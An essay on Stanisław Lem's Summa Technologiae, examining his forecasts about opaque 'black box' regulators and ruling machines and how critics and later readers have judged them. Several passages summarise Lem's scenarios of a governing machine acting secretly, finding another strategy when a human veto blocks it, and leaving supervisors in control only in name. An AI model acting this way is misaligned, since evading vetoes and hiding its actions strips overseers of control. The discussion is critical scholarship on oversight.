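# How Stanisław Lem's forecasts about opaque governing machines have fared

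## What Lem wrote about machines that regulate society

*Summa Technologiae* (1964) is a book of essays about the distant future of technology by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), whom English-speaking readers know mainly for the novel *Solaris*. In its fourth chapter, Lem describes machines that would regulate factories, and later perhaps whole economies, even though nobody, including their designers, would know how they worked. He thought that engineers could build such machines but that no society should let them rule. Much of the difficulty in judging his forecasts comes from confusing these two opinions.

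The full English translation of Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, published in 2013, is by Joanna Zylinska and follows the fourth Polish edition, from 1974. Lem had changed the book for the 1967 and 1974 editions, so a sentence in the English may not have been in the 1964 original.

Lem distrusted prophecy. In the book's opening chapter he mocks experts who had tried it, among them the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, whose 1948 book badly misjudged how atomic weapons would develop up to 1960. Lem adds on page 7 that the consequences of a technology are harder to foresee. His own subject is whatever present knowledge allows, "no matter how improbable" (page 3). On his official website, Lem.pl, he compares the book to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. Much of the book therefore describes what people could build, and only some of it predicts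 what they will build.

Lem took his vocabulary from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The field was prominent from the end of the 1940s to the mid-1960s, as Majewski (2019) recalls in *Excerpts from Between an Animal and a Machine*, and Lem had written an earlier book about it, *Dialogues*. One of his sources, the British psychiatrist Ashby's (1956) textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, has a chapter on the "black box" and a whole part on regulation.

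The device at the centre of Lem's chapter is a black box, a regulator and a homeostat. A black box is a device that people judge only by its inputs and outputs, because they do not know or do not care how it works inside. A regulator is a device or institution that keeps a system, such as a factory or an economy, within chosen limits. A homeostat is a system that restores its own balance when disturbed, as a warm-blooded animal does when it keeps its temperature in frost. Lem uses "regulator" and "homeostat" almost interchangeably, and on page 111 he describes a homeostat as a regulator that keeps its important variables within the bounds it needs to survive.

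### From the intelligence amplifier to the ruling machine

The chapter is titled "Intelectronics", Lem's word for roughly what people now call artificial intelligence. Lem expected the exponential growth of science to slow within thirty to seventy years, because the number of scientists could not keep pace, and he saw thinking machines as one remedy (page 85). He rejected two popular ideas about such machines. He thought that nobody would bother to build an artificial person, for the same reason that no nuclear physicist bothers to turn mercury into gold, and that machines would not "revolt" against people (pages 90 to 92). The harms he went on to describe come from machines that work as intended.

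Lem's argument begins with the intelligence amplifier, a machine that solves problems beyond human ability. He credits the idea to Ashby, whose textbook closes with a section on amplifying intelligence. If a machine multiplied thought by about as much as a crane multiplies a worker's strength, Lem estimates, the result would be an intelligence quotient of 10,000, compared with 180 or 190 for the rarest human scores (pages 93 and 94). The engineer would have to build something cleverer than himself, but any plan of action he wrote for the machine in advance would limit how clever it could be. Lem therefore proposes giving up the plan, treating the machine as a black box and judging it by its answers.

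Lem knew how odd this sounded, and he offered a small experiment as a precedent. Someone had fed powdered iron to a colony of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, and then applied a magnetic field to their aquarium. The strength of the field was the input and the movement of the ciliates was the output. The system followed its own laws, although nobody could draw the construction diagram of a single ciliate (pages 94 and 95). Lem admitted that such trials had led to no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disliked the approach. He used the experiment only to show that people can assemble a working system from parts they do not understand, much as a person can jump a ditch without being able to write down the mechanics.

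In the next subchapter, "The Black Box", Lem turns to more ordinary machinery. People once understood their tools. By the 1960s no single person understood every device in use, but society as a whole still did, because somebody knew the design of each one (page 96). Lem wrote that cybernetics would end this collective understanding. The black boxes of his day were simple enough for an engineer to write down the mathematical function that links input to output. Later ones might regulate production, trade, transport or the treatment of an illness, and nobody, including the designer, would know the function (page 97).

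Lem leaves it unclear why nobody would know such a machine's algorithm. On page 97 he attributes the ignorance mainly to the lack of any need to find out, so a determined research programme could end it. On page 103, writing about a regulator of the whole economy, he says that no one knows its algorithm and that no one can. Perhaps he meant the weaker claim for machines that regulate a single process and the stronger one for the largest machines, but he does not say so.

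Lem is more definite about how the black box would operate. He uses "algorithm" to mean a procedure that specifies every step in advance and lets one predict what the system will do. Very complex systems such as brains and societies have no algorithm in this sense, because they can behave differently on two occasions in the same situation (page 98). An engineer therefore cannot program a black box in the usual way, and the economic regulator described on page 103 learns from its mistakes instead. Lem grants on page 143 that some of this depends on the definition. If an instruction that feedback rewrites as it runs also counts as an algorithm, then a learning machine has one.

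Lem does not know how to build such a box. The task has at least one solution, because evolution produced people, who use their own brains and bodies without knowing how they work. Engineers will have to look for other solutions in biochemistry, living cells or the molecular engineering of solids. Whatever the material, the device has to be complicated, because only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system (page 99). *An Introduction to Cybernetics* states this as the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller can master a situation only to the extent that it has at least as many distinct responses as the situation has possible states.

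In "The Morality of Homeostats", Lem turns from how such machines are built to how they are used. He holds that a moral system, like geometry, rests on axioms that people adopt. A machine that regulates production also needs axioms, which determine whether it should maximise output, profit or its own survival. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, whose plan for a self-regulating steel mill prompted the discussion, left such questions to a board of owners above the machine. Lem thinks this changes little, because a machine ordered to run a plant as well as possible will still make moral decisions, such as dismissing workers or cutting their pay (page 102).

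He then describes a dilemma. If a human manager has to approve every step with moral consequences, the regulator no longer regulates itself, and the manager often cannot see the distant effects either. If it can act without approval, it will affect people's lives in ways its makers did not fully foresee. One regulator that works too well could bankrupt all its rivals and bring down a country's economy. Building labour law into the program would protect the workforce but might shift the damage to competitors or producers abroad. The regulator will not report the harm, because nothing in it registers which effects are harmful, or to whom (pages 102 and 103).

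The obvious way to keep the lower regulators in order is to put a higher one above them. Lem calls this a ruling machine, and he calls rule by such a machine "electrocracy". At first it governs only other machines, and its program requires them to comply with labour law, compete fairly and help end unemployment. Lem grants that this is possible in theory, but he argues that in practice the machine would always act on partial knowledge. It might cause a series of terrible crises in the country before it had learned enough, and its instructions might conflict, as when it has to both automate industry and reduce unemployment (pages 103 and 104).

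Lem next supposes that the machine has brought a prosperous economy into balance, that something threatens this balance, and that the most effective remedy works only in secret. He calls government that hides from people what it is doing to them "cryptocracy". To prevent it, the designers can require the machine to publish every change it intends, and they can give a human advisory body a "safety brake" to halt its decisions. In Lem's example about the birth rate, neither protection works for long. The advisers easily stop a crude plan, but in the great majority of cases they cannot tell whether to use the brake, and if they use it too often, regulation breaks down altogether. If they halt the machine two or three times, it will most likely develop another strategy (page 105).

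Publication fails for a different reason, which is that the machine cannot announce what it is doing to people because it does not have that information. It looks for statistical correlations among millions of social phenomena and uses those that help it keep the balance, but it has no information about their causes (page 106). Lem insists that the machine's failure to explain itself is not cunning.

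Lem suggests that after a century of government by such a machine, every sixth child might have a short tail, or people might be less intelligent overall, since clever people make more trouble for a regulator. On page 107 he calls the whole exercise a *reductio ad absurdum* of the theory of the highest regulator, though he uses the term loosely. A strict reductio proves a premise false by deriving a contradiction from it. Lem derives results that nobody would accept, which count against the decision to hand over power. His argument assumes that the machine works, so these results don't show that such a machine is impossible.

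"Cybernetics and Sociology" argues in general terms that a regulator cannot suspend the laws of the system it regulates and can only choose among the states that system allows. The more features people declare untouchable (private ownership is Lem's example), the fewer options the regulator has, and in the end only force may keep the system steady (page 107). A machine part needs only the information its task requires, whereas people want to know about the whole to which they belong. Even a society designed together with its regulator would not be safe, because societies change their goals, which might then no longer match the machine's (page 108). The paper concludes that regulating social systems by machine is "possible yet undesirable" (page 109).

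Lem wants to replace it with "cybernetic sociology". This science would study how a society's rules and prohibitions work as a feedback mechanism, how much freedom they leave people and how stable they make the society. It would largely disregard the content of customs and beliefs. Lem thinks most such systems of rules, especially in early societies, restricted people more than they needed to (page 110). The science would produce better models of a society but never a final formula for it.

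Lem sees a use for black boxes in that work and doesn't object to using them for single economic or administrative tasks. Scientists could use them to explore questions too complex for an unaided mind, while the decision and the plan of action stayed "in human hands" (page 111).

### Six claims that events can test

The argument contains six claims definite enough to hold against later events. The page numbers are those of the 2013 edition.

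1. Engineers will build machines whose workings no one knows, the engineers included (page 97). Lem's wording there is that such a situation "may arise".
2. These machines will learn from their mistakes and will not follow an algorithm that somebody wrote out beforehand (pages 97, 98 and 103).
3. They will regulate production, transport and medicine (page 97). Here Lem says only that a black box "can be" such a regulator.
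4. Competing regulators will do harm that their makers did not foresee (page 102).
5. Regulators will act on correlations whose causes they do not know (page 106).
6. People with a power of veto will seldom know when to use it, and a machine that they block will find another route (page 105).

### Forecast, warning and recommendation

Claims 1 to 3 are forecasts, although Lem hedges two of them. Their accuracy depends on what people have built and where they use it. Claims 4 and 6 are conditional warnings about what happens once somebody gives such a machine power over things that matter. If no society ever installed a ruling machine, the warning about the veto would go untested at that scale, and the absence of disaster would not count against Lem. Claim 5 has elements of both. A laboratory test can show whether a machine works from correlations, but whether this leads to harm depends on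 what the machine controls.

The third kind of statement is a recommendation. Lem advises people to give no machine power over society as a whole and to keep the decisions for themselves. Events can show whether people followed this advice, but they cannot make it true or false. If people ignored it for a long time and came to no harm, the reasons behind it would be weaker.

Readers who ignore these distinctions can easily praise or blame Lem for the wrong thing. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes pages 94 and 98 as an anticipation of deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks on large datasets. That may be correct, but it concerns only the first two claims. Brown doesn't discuss the pages on ruling machines, and so doesn't assess Lem's warnings. Someone who objected that no electronic ruler governs any country would wrongly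 blame Lem, who had argued against such a ruler rather than promised one.

Lem himself makes the division harder to keep when he returns to ruling machines later in the same chapter and drops the conditional. Control centres that manage production, distribution and research "will emerge and grow" (page 147), first local ones and then others above them for whole countries or continents. People will supervise them, but the problems will be so complex that the supervisors will need machines of their own to check the results. Lem argues that there is no reason to build a coordinating machine unless it handles more variables than a person can, and then no person can judge its results independently. The human controller "only thinks he is" in control, and when two machines disagree, he can do no better than toss a coin (page 149).

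Lem considers a decree forbidding any coordinating machine that is too complex for a person to check, and calls it "pure fiction" because the economy will keep needing more regulation than people can supply. He doubts that limiting the machine to advice would work much better. Each time people overruled it, they would find that its proposal had been the better one, and after several painful lessons they would learn to obey (pages 152 and 153).

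On page 111 Lem recommends that people keep making the decisions, and on page 149 he predicts that they will do so in name only. This is consistent, since people often advise against what they expect to happen. But his objection changes between the two discussions. In the pages on electrocracy, the machine does damage that nobody intended. In the later passage, Lem thinks nonhuman regulators will probably do their tasks better than people would (page 151), but the loss of control itself troubles him. He compares it to having every cell in one's body take orders from a centre outside it, which might bring health and long life but would still feel unnatural (page 152). A well-run society that could no longer check its machines would therefore count against the warnings on pages 102 to 106 and in favour of the forecast on pages 147 to 153.

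The two passages may also come from different years. The latest events Lem mentions on pages 93 to 111 are the thalidomide scandal and the presidency of John F. Kennedy. The subchapter with the gloomier forecast draws on a chess experiment from a Soviet journal of 1966 (page 139) and recalls a power failure in Manhattan "a few years ago" (page 150), presumably the blackout of November 1965, so Lem must have written at least parts of it after the first edition. A comparison of the Polish editions would be needed to show whether he had changed his mind by then or only spelled out what he already believed. He did not change his recommendation. In a note on page 386 he writes that people could physically hand their choices to an "electrobrain ruler", but that this seems unacceptable for other reasons.

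## The late English translation and the readers who credit Lem with foresight

English-speaking readers had no complete text of *Summa Technologiae* until 2013, forty-nine years after it came out in Polish. Readers of German, Russian and Hungarian got it sooner. On his official website, Lem says the book appeared in many languages, "but not in English". According to the Polish literary scholar Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* ("Summa technologiae found in translation"), some Western critics who came to the book through Lem's novels had to rely on versions in other languages, such as Hungarian.

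The literary scholar Peter Swirski and the German software developer Frank Prengel had independently translated parts of the book into English before then. Prengel's version was online by 2004 and included parts of the chapter on thinking machines. In *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* (1997), Swirski also published two interviews with Lem and a translation of "Thirty Years Later", a 1991 essay in which Lem looks back on his predictions. In *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014), the science writer Lee Billings recalls reading the Swirski and Prengel fragments in 2007.

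The complete translation began in 2009, when the University of Minnesota Press and one of its series editors, Mark Poster, approached Joanna Zylinska, a scholar of new media at Goldsmiths, University of London. Lem liked to tell of a "young lady" who had earlier tried to translate the book and had to give up. Zylinska writes in her introduction that the story only spurred her on. She dates her source, the fourth edition, to 1974 but says it has an afterword from 1982, which can't both be true of one printing. Leś cites a fourth edition from 1984, so they may be numbering the editions differently. If Zylinska worked from the later text, some sentences in the English may date from after 1974.

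### Explanations for the delay

Lem blamed others for the late translation, telling an interviewer how much it had affected him that nobody in the West except the Germans had dared to translate the book. The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles thought much of the blame was his. According to Leś, she said that he met proposals for a translation with bluster and doubted that American translators were up to the job. She guessed that he expected "the kind of money Hollywood might pay for the film rights" to a blockbuster. Leś takes the remark as sarcasm, and it is not evidence of what any publisher offered.

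Leś himself points to causes unrelated to any negotiation. Politics made it hard for a writer in communist Poland to keep up scientific contacts abroad, and Lem belonged to no research institution. Foreign readers also knew him as a novelist and treated his essays as a supplement to the fiction. The prose can't have helped either. Billings mentions that Lem invents words and makes his best points in parables and footnotes, and Konior's *Existential Technologies* quotes Lem calling the book "a dreadful text full of showing off". All these explanations could be partly true, and the fact that a translator gave up suggests that the book really was difficult, whatever Lem thought the rights were worth.

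### Influence on AI research in English

The little evidence available suggests that Lem's book, though it described machines like today's, did not help to bring them about. In 2007 Billings attended the Singularity Summit, a conference about the moment when machines more intelligent than people would begin to transform civilisation faster than anyone could predict. He reports in Nautilus that very few of the scientists, technologists and investors he talked to knew the book, or even knew of Lem. This is one journalist's impression of one conference, but popular books on related themes give a similar picture.

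Leś looks at three later writers. In 1991 Lem was openly disappointed that Howard Rheingold had received a large advance for a book on virtual reality. He later called George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* a decent piece of work that had come out thirty years after his own. Leś answers that Dyson was developing an idea from an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, who was therefore a century ahead of Lem. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) is closer to Lem's views, since Kelly also treats nature both as machinery and as an engineer worth imitating. But Kelly never mentions *Summa Technologiae* and refers to Lem only once, citing a short story from memory.

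Kelly seems to have known Lem's fiction but not his theoretical work, and he was not alone. A more recent essay in Big Think notes that several AI companies have named products after *Solaris*, and that *Summa Technologiae* is less known. In *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae* (2013), Hayles found Lem's book interesting mainly for ideas that nobody had yet taken up seriously and for what it reveals about his fiction. Lem may have influenced AI researchers through his novels, or through the German and Russian translations, but none of these writers names a researcher who took an idea from the book.

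Because the translation came so late, Lem cannot be credited with shaping the field, at least in English. The delay also makes his forecasts a fairer test of foresight, because engineers who had never read him cannot have built opaque machines to match them. He may have reasoned well about where the technology was heading, or he and the engineers may have started from the same cybernetic literature.

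### Lem's verdict on his own predictions

In a 1992 interview with Swirski, Lem called the book remarkably successful because "so much of what I wrote there has in the meantime come true". The physicist and writer Giulio Prisco quotes this in a 2014 review, *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, along with Lem's explanation from "Thirty Years Later". Lem thought he had been right so often because he had assumed that engineers would find a "gold mine" in biology.

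His main example in that essay was virtual reality, which he had called "phantomatics". The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* reports that Lem, replying to an old and hostile review by the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, asks whether his success with phantomatics is not enough "to speak of predictive accuracy". A critic in Electronic Book Review points out that the idea was older than Lem. Adolfo Bioy Casares had described such an illusion in his novel *La invención de Morel*, and Plato's cave, whose prisoners take shadows for reality, could be considered one of the first virtual realities.

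Lem was harder on himself about AI. In the comment on his website, he counts virtual reality, cloning and other biotechnology, and the shrinking of machines towards the atomic scale among the things he got right, but says he was wrong to assume "that we would soon create artificial intelligence". He doesn't mention the black box or the ruling machine. Lem died in 2006, before trained neural networks had their great successes, so some of his admirers now put first what he regarded as a failure. His admission still holds for the timing, since few people would call a wait of about sixty years "soon".

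### What readers praised before the chatbots

Some admirers had praised Lem before the full translation appeared. In an afterword to the 2000 Polish edition, which Leś quotes, the critic Jerzy Jarzębski wrote that Lem's ideas about technical civilisation had proved astonishingly accurate. The biophysicist Peter Butko published an essay on the book in English in 2006. According to Konior, he ranked it with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and argued that Lem was the first to treat some of their topics fully. In the passages that Zylinska quotes, Butko praises the book's philosophy more than the accuracy of its predictions. He calls it an "all-encompassing philosophical discourse on evolution" and likes that it does not put humanity on a pedestal.

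In her introduction to Lem's book, Zylinska is surprised by how much he got right. She lists artificial intelligence, bionics, the theory of search engines, virtual reality, nanotechnology and the limits of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. (Lem called the theory of search engines "ariadnology", after the thread that led Theseus out of the labyrinth.) But she thinks the book's lasting importance lies in its philosophical argument.

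In May 2013, the *New Scientist* reviewer found it "amazing how much Lem got right, or even predicted". The list that follows, which Lem's official website reproduces, has the same items as Zylinska's in nearly the same words, except that the technological singularity replaces the search for extraterrestrials. The reviewer very probably took the list from her introduction, so the two verdicts shouldn't count as independent.

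Other reviewers of the translation also gave virtual reality a prominent place. Auerbach lists it first among the subjects in *Devourer of Encyclopedias*, a review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, followed by artificial intelligence. Prisco covers virtual reality, search, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and what he calls Lem's "grim" version of the singularity. On thinking machines, he considers whether they could be conscious and how alien their personalities would be. He also suggests that if the book had appeared in English at once, people might now say "intelectronics" for AI and "ariadnology" for what Google does.

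The review in The New Inquiry quotes a sentence from the pages on ruling machines, in which Lem says that holding a system steady by force produces tyranny and fascism. The reviewer takes this as a comment on the regimes Lem had lived under, which it partly is, but leaves out the regulator he was discussing, a stranger omission. Neither this reviewer nor Prisco mentions the black box, nor does Zylinska in her introduction.

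Billings came closer in his Nautilus essay. He gives the usual list of Lem's names for virtual reality, nanotechnology, cognitive enhancement, artificial life, search and AI, but he also writes about superhuman minds that would come from processes people do not entirely understand. This is the idea of the black box, though he does not use the term. He thinks Lem's great weakness was his faith that people would always strive to improve.

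Billings was surprised that most of Lem's predictions concerned the same topics he had just heard about at the Singularity Summit, and that they felt as fresh. But much of the talk there was itself speculation about things nobody had built, such as whole-brain emulation or molecular machines. The overlap between Lem's predictions in 1964 and those of futurists in 2007 shows that he was early, but not yet that he was right.

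### The black box moves to the front

AI then began to appear in the titles of writing about Lem. Konior published "The Gnostic Machine", an essay on artificial intelligence in *Summa Technologiae*, in 2023, and *The New Yorker* published Rivka Galchen's "Thinking About A.I. with Stanisław Lem" in 2024. Brown, who lists both, is the reader who puts the black box first. He credits Lem with foreseeing that people would get machine intelligence by something like evolution rather than design, and that the result would be alien to them.

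Besides the pages on the black box, Brown supports this with pages 141 and 142, where Lem argues that a device which works "more or less" well is a better model of the mind than one that follows strict logic. Lem then points to perceptrons, early artificial neural networks that learned to recognise simple shapes such as letters and digits. Brown also quotes the end of the book, where Lem admires the genetic code because it "constructs philosophers", while human language constructs only philosophies. On the second claim, he compares today's language models, whose uneven strengths and weaknesses differ from those of humans, with Lem's warnings against imagining machines as artificial people.

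This is the most specific case any of these admirers makes, because it rests on a method and not just a subject heading. However, perceptrons already existed when Lem wrote, so on those pages he was backing an existing approach rather than inventing one. Whether trained networks are opaque in the way he described is a separate question.

Some of Brown's other examples are weaker. He sees a forerunner of the chatbot in a giant gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers, which its designer improves step by step until it can reason (pages 130 and 131). Lem used the gramophone to ask at what point such a machine would become conscious, not to predict a product. Brown also cites Lem's fiction, including *Golem XIV*, in which a military supercomputer loses interest in the Pentagon's aims. That may be Lem's best-known anticipation of an AI that refuses its makers' goals, but a novelist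 does not assert that a story's events will happen.

The emphasis did shift towards AI, but Brown is the main source for the idea that readers now value Lem above all for the black box. When Prisco republished his 2014 review in Turing Church's *Strange consciousness*, he introduced it with thoughts about the living ocean in *Solaris* and whether mindless physics could pass for intelligence. In *Existential Technologies*, Konior asks whether people steer technology at all, a wider question than whether they understand a particular machine. Swirski (2022), one of those who first brought Lem into English, has grown doubtful, concluding that futurology and science fiction, Lem's included, are not the best places to look for enlightenment about the future.

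### Must people yield their agency?

In Nautilus, Billings finds a paradox early in the book: to keep control of our fate, we must "yield our agency to minds exponentially more powerful than our own". He presents it as the basis of everything Lem says about the singularity.

Lem does make a similar point about science. On page 83 he describes an "information barrier", the point at which there are too few scientists to keep up with the growth of information. To get past it, a civilisation would have to change how it acquires knowledge. It could build intelligence amplifiers that would soon surpass human scientists, or set up an "information farm" that would extract knowledge from nature without any brain, human or electronic (page 86). Earlier, on pages 39 and 40, he writes that people would need a series of intermediaries between themselves and nature, each more powerful than the last and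 in some sense "cleverer" than its designer.

But Lem wants those intermediaries so that people can extend their control over the material world, and he immediately adds that "cleverer" does not yet mean "rebellious". On page 39 he dismisses as fiction the idea of a synthetic civilisation that would remove people from every field of activity. He treats the machines as instruments for finding things out, and nothing he says in these pages implies that people must let them decide what to do with the findings.

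Billings also makes the outcome sound more inevitable than Lem does. In his summary, a civilisation that wants to avoid decay cannot avoid human obsolescence "in one form or another". Lem describes the struggle with the information barrier as a game against nature with three possible results, though he says there may be more (page 85). The civilisation wins if it breaks through the barrier, draws if it builds an artificial world and goes on developing shut inside it, and loses if it runs short of scientists and has to give up whole branches of research. Even after a loss, Lem expects rises and falls over hundreds of years, not necessarily a decline (page 89).

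Lem's view of machines that rule is almost the opposite of the one Billings attributes to him. He writes on page 108 that a society has to keep "the burden of having to decide about its own fate" and must not hand this freedom over to a cybernetic regulator. His reason is that the society's goals may drift away from the machine's. A machine that does research doesn't raise this problem as long as people still decide what the research is for, so Lem can welcome incomprehensible machines that do research while rejecting those that govern.

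Billings could have found better support in Lem's later forecast that human supervisors will be in control in name only. But even there, Lem regards surrendering control as a loss, not as a way of keeping it. Billings's sentence therefore fairly describes what Lem thought science would need but misstates how he thought people should govern themselves.

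## The critics who found the chapter dated, unsound or blind to politics

Before Billings, the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski had also made Lem sound keener on rule by machine than Lem was. He reviewed the new book in November 1964 in *Twórczość*, then Poland's leading literary monthly, and called Lem an outstanding ideologist of "scientistic technocracy". Lem never forgot it. Later critics attacked the idea of the black box, the chapter's accuracy and its omission of politics.

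### Kołakowski's charge of technocracy

Kołakowski had begun as a militant Marxist, but by the time of the review the party had labelled him a "revisionist". Kolwas (2010), in *Kołakowski i Lem*, identifies three complaints in the review: that Lem mixed solid information about present science with unreal descriptions of future machines, that he believed technology could in principle solve any problem, and that he expected far too much of cybernetics, especially in its effect on culture.

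Kołakowski thought science fiction was useful for showing people that seemingly fixed features of their world might change, but he objected that Lem wrote about fantasies as though they were within reach. He joked that technological dreamers in Poland hoped for a telephone that could connect Warsaw with the suburb of Pruszków, or for razor blades that shaved. The joke has aged, but the complaint fits Lem's pages on the black box fairly well. Lem admits that "very large black boxes" do not exist yet (page 98) and that he does not know whether engineers should look for them in biology or elsewhere, but a few lines later he writes that "we are halfway there!" (page 99). His only grounds are that people know what they are looking for and that evolution has produced such a box once.

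The second complaint, made by Kołakowski, is about technocracy. If he had meant government by experts, as the word usually does, the book would refute him. Leś quotes Lem as saying that every form of homeostasis that uses a ruling machine is undesirable, and adds that in *Dialogues* Lem had already warned against rule by bureaucrats. The passage most likely to mislead a reader on this point describes people learning to obey the machine because its advice is better. But Lem wrote at least parts of the subchapter containing it after the first edition, so it probably did not prompt the complaint.

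But Kołakowski used the word in his own sense, for anyone convinced that every real human problem has a technical solution, whether or not anybody ever finds it. According to Kolwas, he granted that Lem was no "euphoric admirer" of everything progress brings and that the book was full of dangers and conflicts. He objected that Lem dismissed metaphysical questions as useless both for explaining the world and for relieving human troubles. A person can dismiss such questions and still oppose a ruling machine, so Lem's rejection of electrocracy doesn't rebut his criticism.

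Lem tried to answer Kołakowski in 1965, in a debate about the book in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*. He said he was an ideologist of technocracy about as much as a man in a dinghy on the open sea is an ideologist for believing that he had better use his oars, sail and mast well. He had kept repeating that only another technology can cure the ill effects of technology because he thought it was true, not out of enthusiasm. This answers the suggestion that Lem was a booster. It is a weaker answer to Kołakowski's main point, that people also have problems that aren't technical, because the man in the dinghy has one urgent problem and it is technical.

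Kołakowski also criticised Lem's grounds for rejecting electrocracy, or rule by machine. A black box acts on axioms that people have given it, and people have scruples that stop them from handing it full power. Kołakowski called both the axioms and the scruples "unconditional values", meaning that no experience could correct them, and he considered them ultimately metaphysical. If so, Lem's rejection of electrocracy relied on the kind of untestable belief that he thought socially harmful. Kołakowski concluded that Lem had become a philosopher in spite of himself.

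The chapter contains a reply to Kołakowski's objection. Where Lem compares morality with geometry, he adds that "this agreement and this decision are up to us" (page 100). He never claims that science selects moral axioms, so he can consistently reject the ruling machine in the name of values he shares with his readers. But if the axioms are a matter of agreement, Lem cannot say that a society which knowingly accepted the machine, including the tails, would be making a mistake. He can only expect that his readers would hate to live in it. Kołakowski had found a real gap in Lem's ethics, but it does not weaken Lem's account of how the machine would behave.

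The third complaint, which has little to do with regulators, concerns Lem's argument that cybernetics could describe human behaviour more exactly than novels do, and that this explained a crisis in literature. Kołakowski answered that the crisis should then have begun with Hippocrates, who described people medically more than two thousand years earlier. Lem dropped the chapter on art and technology from later editions and, Kolwas reports, came to regret it.

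### The second quarrel, about virtual reality

The two men resumed the argument in 1991 in the popular science monthly *Wiedza i Życie*. Kołakowski had reprinted his review unchanged in a collection two years earlier, and Lem was indignant that he had ignored what engineers had built since he wrote it. In his reply, "Thirty Years Later", Lem claimed success for phantomatics, his word for illusions that nobody could tell from the real world. One of his examples was the company W-Industries, which forbade its staff to drive for half an hour after a session in a driving simulator. Lem reasoned that if the company needed such a rule, people could already confuse the simulated road with the real one.

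Kołakowski replied that he had never ruled out progress in making illusions. He had called a perfect illusion a fantasy, and he said that nobody had produced one. People still could not have a convincing erotic encounter with the young Greta Garbo, for example. He also mocked Lem as a prophet who felt that humanity had not admired him enough.

Kołakowski was right about the state of the equipment, and Kolwas agrees that in 2010 it still fell short of Lem's description. Lem had the stronger argument about principle, because a crude version of a machine is some evidence that a good one can be built. He later withdrew part of his claim, confessing to "triumphalism" in an essay collected in 1996. He wrote that phantomatics compares with the virtual reality of the time roughly as a new Mercedes does with the steam-driven three-wheeler that the French engineer Cugnot built in 1769.

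This exchange was about phantomatics, not regulators. It shows at most that events vindicated Lem against Kołakowski on virtual reality, and the admission of triumphalism does not weaken the forecast about black boxes. The exchange did not change Kołakowski's mind, and he repeated his old opinion of Lem in a book of interviews that came out in 2008.

Kolwas concludes that the two could not agree because they started from different metaphysical assumptions. Lem's style probably made agreement harder. David Wittenberg, a literary scholar who published an essay on the book in 2013, finds several narrators in it, some solemn and some satirical, who do not always agree. A reader who assumes the solemn narrators speak for Lem could easily conclude that he was a technocrat.

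### Mejbaum's attack on the black box

Wacław Mejbaum, another participant in the debate in *Studia Filozoficzne*, criticized the black box itself, which Kołakowski largely did not. Okołowski (2003), in *Stanisław Lem*, dates the debate to the journal's second issue of 1965. Lem wrote afterwards that he was astonished by how radical Mejbaum's position on black boxes was, and that it amounted to an almost frontal attack on contemporary cybernetics. Leś, who quotes this, gives only Lem's side, which shows that Lem thought Mejbaum was rejecting the whole approach but does not explain Mejbaum's reasons.

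A philosopher could have had good grounds for objecting, whether or not they were Mejbaum's. Somebody who knows only a device's past inputs and outputs can't be sure how it will behave in a new situation, because many different mechanisms could have produced the same record, and they might behave differently there. This matters far more for the regulator of an economy than for a toy, because a crisis is likely to be a situation that nobody has tested.

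The first of two possible answers in Lem's chapter is that understood designs are less safe than they look. Lem points out on page 98 that an engineer's algorithm only "seems" to foresee everything, and that a bridge will collapse if it meets forces larger than its designer allowed for. This is true, but after a collapse the engineers can find the wrong assumption in their calculations and build the next bridge differently, while the owner of a black box has no calculations to check.

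The second answer is that people already rely on black boxes, since they use their own brains and bodies without knowing how they work. Lem illustrates this with the old story of the centipede that tried to work out how it knew which leg to lift next and starved to death because it could no longer walk (page 97). But he also acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. On page 99 an imaginary opponent objects that nature took billions of years of trial and error to arrive at the brain, and that engineers cannot wait that long. Lem admits he has no solution.

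Paweł Majewski, the Polish scholar whose recollection of cybernetics appeared earlier, also sees a difficulty in Lem's claim that evolution gave people no insight into their own brains because they had no use for it. That explanation requires evolution to favour only what helps survival, yet Lem writes elsewhere about evolution's excesses. Lem may still be right that people act without knowing how, but his explanation of why they don't know is shakier.

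Nobody in the debate could point to the kind of machine Lem had in mind. Engineers have since trained many that work well, which counts against anyone who thought them impossible but does not settle whether people should trust one with an economy. Lem had hoped for colleagues who would develop his ideas, but according to Leś he mostly received corrections to his terms and methods. In places his reply reads like a student's thesis defense.

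### Majewski's verdict that the chapter had dated

Majewski's own book about Lem, *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Polish 2007, English 2018), treats *Summa Technologiae* with great respect. But Majewski thinks the chapter on thinking machines has aged worst, because computers, both as a technology and in their place in society, developed in a completely different direction from the one Lem expected.

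This was a sensible thing to say in 2007. The computers people used sat on desks in homes and offices and did not regulate factories or states. They followed instructions programmers had written line by line, whereas Lem had insisted that nobody could program a black box with an algorithm. Lem had also hoped for systems that would select and order knowledge, but Majewski describes the internet as a practically infinite space of chaotic information, though he allows that search algorithms were getting closer to Lem's idea. Majewski's picture of AI research also comes from another period. He takes his definition from a 1996 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and lists the field's main tasks as chess, proving theorems, recognizing images and understanding language. He mentions neural networks only in passing, as part of a project to build an artificial brain.

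Majewski suggested the computer, the tablet and the smartphone as present-day black boxes, since only experts can understand how they work. He called them "nearly" what Lem meant, but they are not very close to Lem's own description, in which even the designer of a black box would not know how it worked. Majewski gave no example of such a machine, understandably, since few in daily use in 2007 would have qualified.

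Learning machines have overturned this half of his verdict. Today's leading AI systems acquire their behaviour through training, instead of having it written out in advance by their builders. Lem mentions a program that translates from one language into another as an example of an algorithm, and so as something other than a black box (pages 97 and 98). Translation programs are now trained networks, which are closer to Lem's black box than to the algorithm he used them to illustrate. Majewski also remarked that phones and tablets are not intelligence amplifiers. This was fair as a comment on the devices, but many people now use them to consult AI systems that fit the term much better.

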